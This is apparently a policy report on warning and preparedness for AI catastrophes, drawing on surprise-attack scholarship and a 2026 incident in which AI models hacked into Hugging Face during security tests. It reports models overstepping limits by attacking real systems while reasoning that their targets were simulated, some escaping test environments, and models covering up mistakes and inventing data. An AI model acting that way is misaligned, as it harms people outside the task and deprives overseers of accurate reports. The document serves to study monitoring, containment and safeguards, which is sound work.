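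Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that nothing is real. This lowers the warning threshold and will produce some false alarms, but the model's claim that people were simulated was so unreliable that evaluators lose little by disregarding it.

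### Heard but dismissed

The employees' warning became public only on September 29. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a *New York Times* report, describes emails in which the two employees raised their concern with top executives. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. According to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

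This is close to what Betts described. The warning reached people with the power to act on it, but they put a schedule they had already committed to first. OpenAI also had the means to respond. An employee told Booth that the company did not by default monitor models undergoing evaluation, though it carefully monitored agents working elsewhere in the company. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards the company uses on released products would have identified the attack as unsafe.

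Reporters went looking for an ignored warning after something had gone wrong, which is a weakness of all such cases. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other internal warnings were not followed by harm. There may have been many, since Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traces staff concerns about security to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Executives who have heard such warnings for years without a disaster may discount the next one, as Elazar's colleagues did in October 1973.

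Familiarity may also have made the other signs seem less alarming. "Externally, this feels like a big warning shot", the same employee told Booth, but inside the company related incidents "have been happening for a while". The company usually patched each escape route as it turned up. An outage in early July was also ambiguous, because computer services fail for many ordinary reasons.

### What companies and governments did next

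The response to the attack itself was faster. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests and tightened its monitoring. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

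That is one serious incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, far more false alarms than any military agency could tolerate. It was manageable only because software read the transcripts. Claude found the four incidents again, which is mildly reassuring about the method, but this cannot show what Claude overlooked, and Claude was checking the work of other Claude models.

Governments did less. On September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to four layers of control. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets them out, each company should have:

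- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

One clause asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, clearly a response to the summer's incidents. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it acknowledges that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. Signatories and officials disagreed about what it had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were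 "accepting responsibility". Because both men could welcome it, the accord resembles the vaguely worded joint estimates that Kitchens criticised.

### Will a warning shot be enough?

People in AI policy use "warning shot" for an incident short of catastrophe that might move people to act. The hope is that an actual event will persuade people when reports and forecasts have not. For example, the United States created its Advanced Research Projects Agency in 1958 because the Soviet Union had launched the Sputnik satellite the year before. Events in the summer of 2026 give this view some support. Two employees' emails changed nothing at OpenAI, but after the attack the company stopped training its strongest models. Mills reports that the incidents also led top AI executives to call for slower development and stronger regulation.

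Pessimists can point to disasters that followed clear warnings. The Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* lists intelligence reports before September 11, engineers' fears about the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*, the bad mortgages that preceded the 2008 financial crisis, and studies predicting that a tsunami could overwhelm the Fukushima nuclear plant. The article concedes that not every warning warrants drastic action, and its list contains only warnings that came true. Most of these warnings were memos and analyses, which are easier to overlook than a break-in at a real company.

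A warning shot can also be ambiguous. The damage at Hugging Face was limited, and Mills found that some people at OpenAI regard the attack as a one-off that arose from unusual testing of an unreleased model. Other executives and safety researchers have little confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour. More incidents may not settle the matter. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes, but these included failed attempts, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. People can react to so many episodes with alarm, or come to see such behaviour as normal for AI models.

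The most worrying possibility is that no warning shot comes before a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system with aims contrary to ours might behave well while it was weak and act against people only when it expected to win. The incidents of 2026 show that current models misbehave visibly before they are capable of catastrophe, which counts against the strongest version of his argument. But later models might not, and AISI finds that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

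People may draw too narrow a lesson even from a warning shot that everyone accepts. Betts saw the same risk in the obvious lesson of the 1973 war. Developers who fix only the specific gap that let models reach Hugging Face will be safer from a repeat of that attack, but perhaps not from much else.

### How AI differs from an enemy state

A government watching a foreign army collects its own evidence with satellites, intercepts and agents, but AI developers hold most of the evidence about their systems. OpenAI's internal-only research model carried out much of the Hugging Face attack, so outsiders could not have tested it beforehand without the company's help. Booth notes that no law compelled OpenAI to disclose the attack. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. But a government can order a company within its jurisdiction to open its records, a power it lacks over a foreign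 army. If governments used that power, warning about AI could be easier in this respect than military warning.

There may also be no hostile planner behind an AI danger. Egypt staged exercises to lull Israel, whereas the models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. A danger that does not adapt to the people watching it is easier to learn about, and some of forecasters' skill in tournaments might carry over to it. But this advantage is not secure. According to 杨's summary, the *Times* report includes OpenAI models that covered up their own mistakes and invented data, and criminals or foreign governments who use AI will hide their plans as they always have.

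AI incidents are frequent and some become public, so researchers can compare cases, reproduce them and check whether a fix worked, as AISI did when it reran its July test in simulation. Analysts of surprise attack never had that chance, because attacks are rare and each side keeps its preparations secret. Studying incidents this way is the best reason to think that people can get better at telling dangerous AI behaviour from harmless oddities.

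People trying to predict AI catastrophes have no past examples to study. Gat could work from a list of past surprise attacks, but no such list exists for AI catastrophes, so nobody can calculate what share of them a given warning threshold would catch. Counting small incidents instead helps only if they have the same causes as catastrophes, and nobody knows whether they do. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has to go mostly by how much harm a false alarm or a missed warning would do. Monitoring every test does little harm if the warning is false, so weak evidence can justify it, as it could justify the hundred extra tanks that Israel sent to the Golan Heights. Halting development is more like calling up the reserves, and leaders will ask for much stronger evidence before they do it.

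## What would AI governance look like if warning could not be relied on?

Governments and AI companies would rely more on standing safeguards, such as monitoring every test and keeping test models off the internet, which protect people whether or not anyone has given a warning. They would still need triggered safeguards, which take effect only after a warning, because some measures, such as a halt to training, are too burdensome to keep up all the time. But they would prepare those measures in advance and would not count on a clear alarm arriving in time. Military planners had begun to think this way about surprise attack two decades before Betts's 1978 article.

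### Forces that survive the first blow

Albert Wohlstetter, whose wife Roberta wrote the study of Pearl Harbor, worked at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. His paper *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958) argued that a country deters an attack only if it can strike back after suffering one. It was a reply to the view, held by most Western commentators in the late 1950s, that nuclear war had become very unlikely because each side could destroy the other. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving an attack by those missiles, even if all ten stood at separate sites in very strong shelters.

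Wohlstetter also criticised plans that counted on plenty of warning. Analysts assumed that Soviet bombers would fly over the Arctic and through the American radar line, perhaps after days of visible troop movements. He called these "Western-preferred Soviet strategies" and expected that the Soviet Union would become able to attack with almost no warning. He therefore wanted planners to judge a weapon by whether it could operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive an attack, receive the order to retaliate, and destroy its target.

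Readiness of this kind was expensive and had dangers of its own. American bombers spent about 4 percent of their time in the air in 1956, and Wohlstetter thought keeping a third of them airborne continuously would be extremely costly. More armed bombers in the air would also mean more accidents. Standing safeguards can create new problems, as Betts later found intelligence reforms do.

A force that can survive an attack also gives its commanders time to doubt an alarm. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point in 1960 in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, where he asked for forces that would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flashed. Such forces reduce the harm from both missed attacks and false alarms, even if the warning system becomes no more accurate.

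After explaining why surprise happens, Betts turned to preparing for it, first in the article *Hedging Against Surprise Attack* (1981) and then in *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982), which applied the idea to NATO's defence of Western Europe. NATO had no forces to spare, so he thought it vital to ensure that those it had "can be brought to bear when needed". According to O'Rourke's 1983 review, *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, Betts recommended preparing firing positions and altering the terrain beforehand so that troops could respond faster and more flexibly. He also thought it dangerous to assume that such a diverse alliance would mobilise promptly and together, even with warning. O'Rourke mentions a NATO study which found that full readiness would take most of a week after governments had authorised it.

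In *Warning and Surprise*, Cochrane (1992), a US Army colonel, treats warning and readiness as substitutes. The paper draws on Ephraim Kam, not Betts. A country that is always ready to fight needs no warning, and one without an army needs a great deal. Planners risk defeat if they overestimate how much warning they will get, and waste money if they underestimate it. Cochrane advises them to work out how much warning their forces need, then estimate realistically how long detection, analysis and a political decision will take.

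Healey (2022), in *Preparing for Inevitable Cyber Surprise*, cites Betts's book and applies its argument to computer networks, where a defender sees nothing like tanks massing on a border. He wants the United States and its allies to assume in their planning that a first cyberattack will probably come and probably succeed. He thinks better intelligence would help but would seldom be decisive.

### What a standing safeguard is worth

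A calculation with numbers invented for this report shows how much protection a government loses by waiting for a warning. Suppose a threat has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year and would cause 1,000 units of harm, so the expected loss is 10 units a year. Suppose also that a safeguard halves the loss once it is in place, whether it is standing or adopted after a warning. A standing safeguard then saves 5 units a year.

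A triggered safeguard saves that much only if a warning comes, leaders act on it, and they act in time. Meneses Ciuffardi notes in a review of *Surprise Attack* that victims have sometimes detected an attack and ordered mobilisation with too little time left to react. If the chances of success at the three steps are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the triggered safeguard works one time in five and saves 1 unit a year.

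| Hypothetical case | Warning comes | Leaders act | They are in time | Triggered safeguard saves | Standing safeguard saves | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable response | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Perfect warning, same leaders | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 5.0 | 3.75 |
| Reliable at every step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

In the first case, a government should be willing to pay up to 4 units a year more for the standing safeguard. Perfect warning barely changes that amount, because leaders still ignore half the warnings and respond too late to half of the rest, but improving every step changes it a great deal.

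The standing safeguard saves five times as much in the first case, however likely or harmful the threat is. But whether it is worth buying depends on the threat. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, the difference would be only 0.4 units, and the safeguard might cost more than that. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree on which safeguard protects better but disagree on whether it is worth buying.

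The most obvious objection to standing safeguards is that they cost money and delay or prevent benefits every year, though in most years nothing happens. This rules out a permanent halt to AI training for anyone who expects AI to do much good, but it is a weak objection to monitoring tests. Triggered safeguards also have recurring costs, because every false alarm sets them off. Meneses Ciuffardi points out that even a partial mobilisation is expensive, and that an attacker can call off the attack as often as he likes.

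In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) answers the cost objection by arguing that safety can be a competitive advantage. Accidents, misuse and disruption reduce the benefits a country gets from AI, so a slower but more careful adopter could overtake the leader. Jackson relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, whereas Betts blamed intelligence failures mostly on human judgment. Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical and assume that advanced AI brings large benefits. They show how careful countries could take the lead, but not how likely that is.

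### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated safety measure if an AI model reaches a stated capability. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it has put specified protections in place. Nobody has to predict when a model will reach that capability. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares the tests that support such promises to tripwires. Deciding on the response beforehand should also make leaders more likely to act, because they do not have to start debating what to do when a release date is close.

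Somebody must still detect that the model has crossed the threshold, and the company must keep its word. Capability evaluations can miss a dangerous ability. Mengesha and colleagues add that developers have published substantially different thresholds and that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and now makes any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. A government could check and enforce these promises if it had the legal power and the technical staff.

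Vague thresholds may also discourage companies from cooperating. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When the players did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Each expected the others to hold back. AI companies have more at stake than these players, but they have the same reason to doubt one another.

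### Planning without a forecast

Robust decision making is a method for choosing policies when people cannot agree on a forecast. Planners test each candidate policy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for those in which it fails. They then change the policy, or agree on signs that should prompt a change later. A robust policy does acceptably well across many futures, including those in which warning fails, though it may not be the best in any of them.

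The usual alternative is to rank threats by likelihood and prepare for the top ones. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's list from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease before they had symptoms or without ever having any, as happened with COVID-19. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) makes a similar complaint about American strategy. Chorev and Predd note that the attacks of September 11, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each upset a president's plans, although officials could have foreseen many of the trends behind them. They want the US government to prepare for crises caused by AI whether or not its officials expect rapid progress.

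In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues published a small trial of capability-based planning for AI, which draws on robust decision making. A "capability" is something a government can do, such as cutting off a model that is already in use. The team wrote 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both numbers) of four kinds: loss of control of AI, use of AI to concentrate power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each kind they varied three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these were whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had access to the technology, and whether the AI acted without human approval. They did this partly to avoid the bias of an American planning exercise in which 12 of 15 scenarios concerned terrorism.

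For each capability in each scenario, the raters asked whether the government would need it, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rated the capability's effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. They then counted how often each capability passed five different rules, rather than adding the ratings into a total score.

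| Decision rule | What a capability must do to pass |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | Help at least partly, at no cost beyond money and effort |
| Load-bearing | Help at least partly, and have no substitute |
| Worst-case | Meet the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

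Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start on these before deciding how much risk to accept. But a capability that helps only partly can pass under four of the five rules, which explains some of the agreement. Under the decisive-only rule, mobilising institutions passed in just 4 percent of scenarios, while containing models already in use passed in 32 percent, the highest share.

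The raters thought governments would have to prepare all but one of the capabilities in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a half-prepared government might be little better off than an unprepared one.

These results are very tentative. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each. The raters were the researchers themselves, and they often had to guess because no government has handled such a crisis. They gave every scenario equal weight, so the results depend partly on which scenarios were included. The method also does not show how a government should divide its budget or when it should act. The team's cheapest advice is sensible even if the ratings are wrong. It is that governments should name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check that it has working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators.

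### Keeping plans alive

Mengesha, who also led the August trial, argues that AI companies assume in their safety policies that prevention will succeed. If a model escaped, the company, its cloud provider and the authorities might be discussing what to do for the first time. He proposes a registry in which each of them files plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside. A public authority would look for gaps between the plans. Companies might post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when the conditions in their own plans were met.

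He also explains that companies underinvest in such preparation because the company that slows down or keeps spare capacity bears the cost, while everyone shares the benefit. A registry would not fully solve this, and Mengesha admits that companies could file plans they do not intend to carry out or cannot carry out. The plans would still depend on somebody recognising the trigger.

Preparedness also decays, much as Wilensky said of intelligence. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, continuous monitoring shrinks to occasional check-ins. The American terrorism scenarios, which date from the mid-2000s, kept shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Regular exercises and fixed review dates help. Safeguards that are part of everyday work probably last longer than emergency plans, which can be out of date for years before anyone notices. For example,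 a default setting that keeps test models off the internet works without anyone having to remember it.

### A remedy prepared for another danger

A safeguard built against one danger can also help against another. Cryptographers developed post-quantum standards because future quantum computers could break much of the older cryptography that protects the internet. The main standards rely on different mathematical problems, which involve lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). They could therefore also help if an AI system found a weakness in one of the older algorithms before anyone had built such a quantum computer.

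Organisations that had already switched to the new standards would probably be safe without any warning. The others could switch at once and would not have to wait years for someone to design replacements. A warning would still be valuable to them, because they would be unprotected until they switched, and news of the weakness would give them a reason to hurry.

That warning would come only if the discoverer wanted to fix the problem. A hostile government that found the same weakness would keep quiet, and only organisations that had already switched would be protected. Switching cannot protect messages already intercepted and stored. The new standards may not stay secure either, since an AI system might find a weakness in lattice cryptography too.

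### Should governments wait for evidence?

Some critics think governments should not restrict AI until they have better evidence of danger, because a safeguard against a danger that does not exist has costs and no benefits. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that whether weak evidence justifies delay depends on the kind of regulation. It can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with AI, but it is a poor reason to postpone rules about how they work, such as duties to register models, report incidents and let outsiders assess risks, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. They answer the objection that these would burden developers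 by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding of them. That is a good answer for those companies, but less so for smaller ones.

Their argument is convincing but incomplete. Most of the 15 measures improve warning, but an incident report, for example, does not stop a model from escaping, and an official can ignore it like any other warning. They also don't say how much evidence a government needs before it imposes a standing safeguard that restricts developers.

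In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest choosing policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They still favour resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. Whatever the future of AI, they would support measures such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and help for software developers who use AI to defend against cyberattacks. They also point out that limits on access to dangerous biological materials work against terrorists with or without AI. People can therefore support many standing safeguards without believing forecasts of catastrophe.

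This common ground does not extend to open models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available, so that more people can use it for defence and society does not depend on a few companies. They admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Restricting access has the opposite advantages and drawbacks, so neither policy is robust across both futures. They recommend cautiously promoting openness while being ready to change course. Knowing when to change course depends on warning, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

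### Losses nobody can undo

Jackson's argument is strongest for damaging incidents that fall well short of a national catastrophe, because recovery plans are useless when nobody can recover from the loss. Wohlstetter was thinking about a catastrophe, but the missiles that survived a Soviet attack would not have saved American cities. They were meant to deter Soviet leaders from attacking, and deterrence does not work against accidents.

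Safeguards against irreversible harm therefore have to prevent it or stop it early. In the trial by Mengesha and colleagues, the capabilities that only the existential scenarios required were all forms of containment: cutting off computing power, models, their deployment or the infrastructure they run on. A government can build these capabilities in advance, but somebody must still notice the danger and order their use. So better warning is especially valuable where a failure would be worst, even though nobody can rely on it.

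Cochrane recommends a graduated response, in which stronger warnings trigger more disruptive preparations. An AI company could restrict a model's access to other systems at a weak sign of trouble, suspend its use at a stronger one, and halt training only on serious evidence. It would have to build and test the means for each step in advance.
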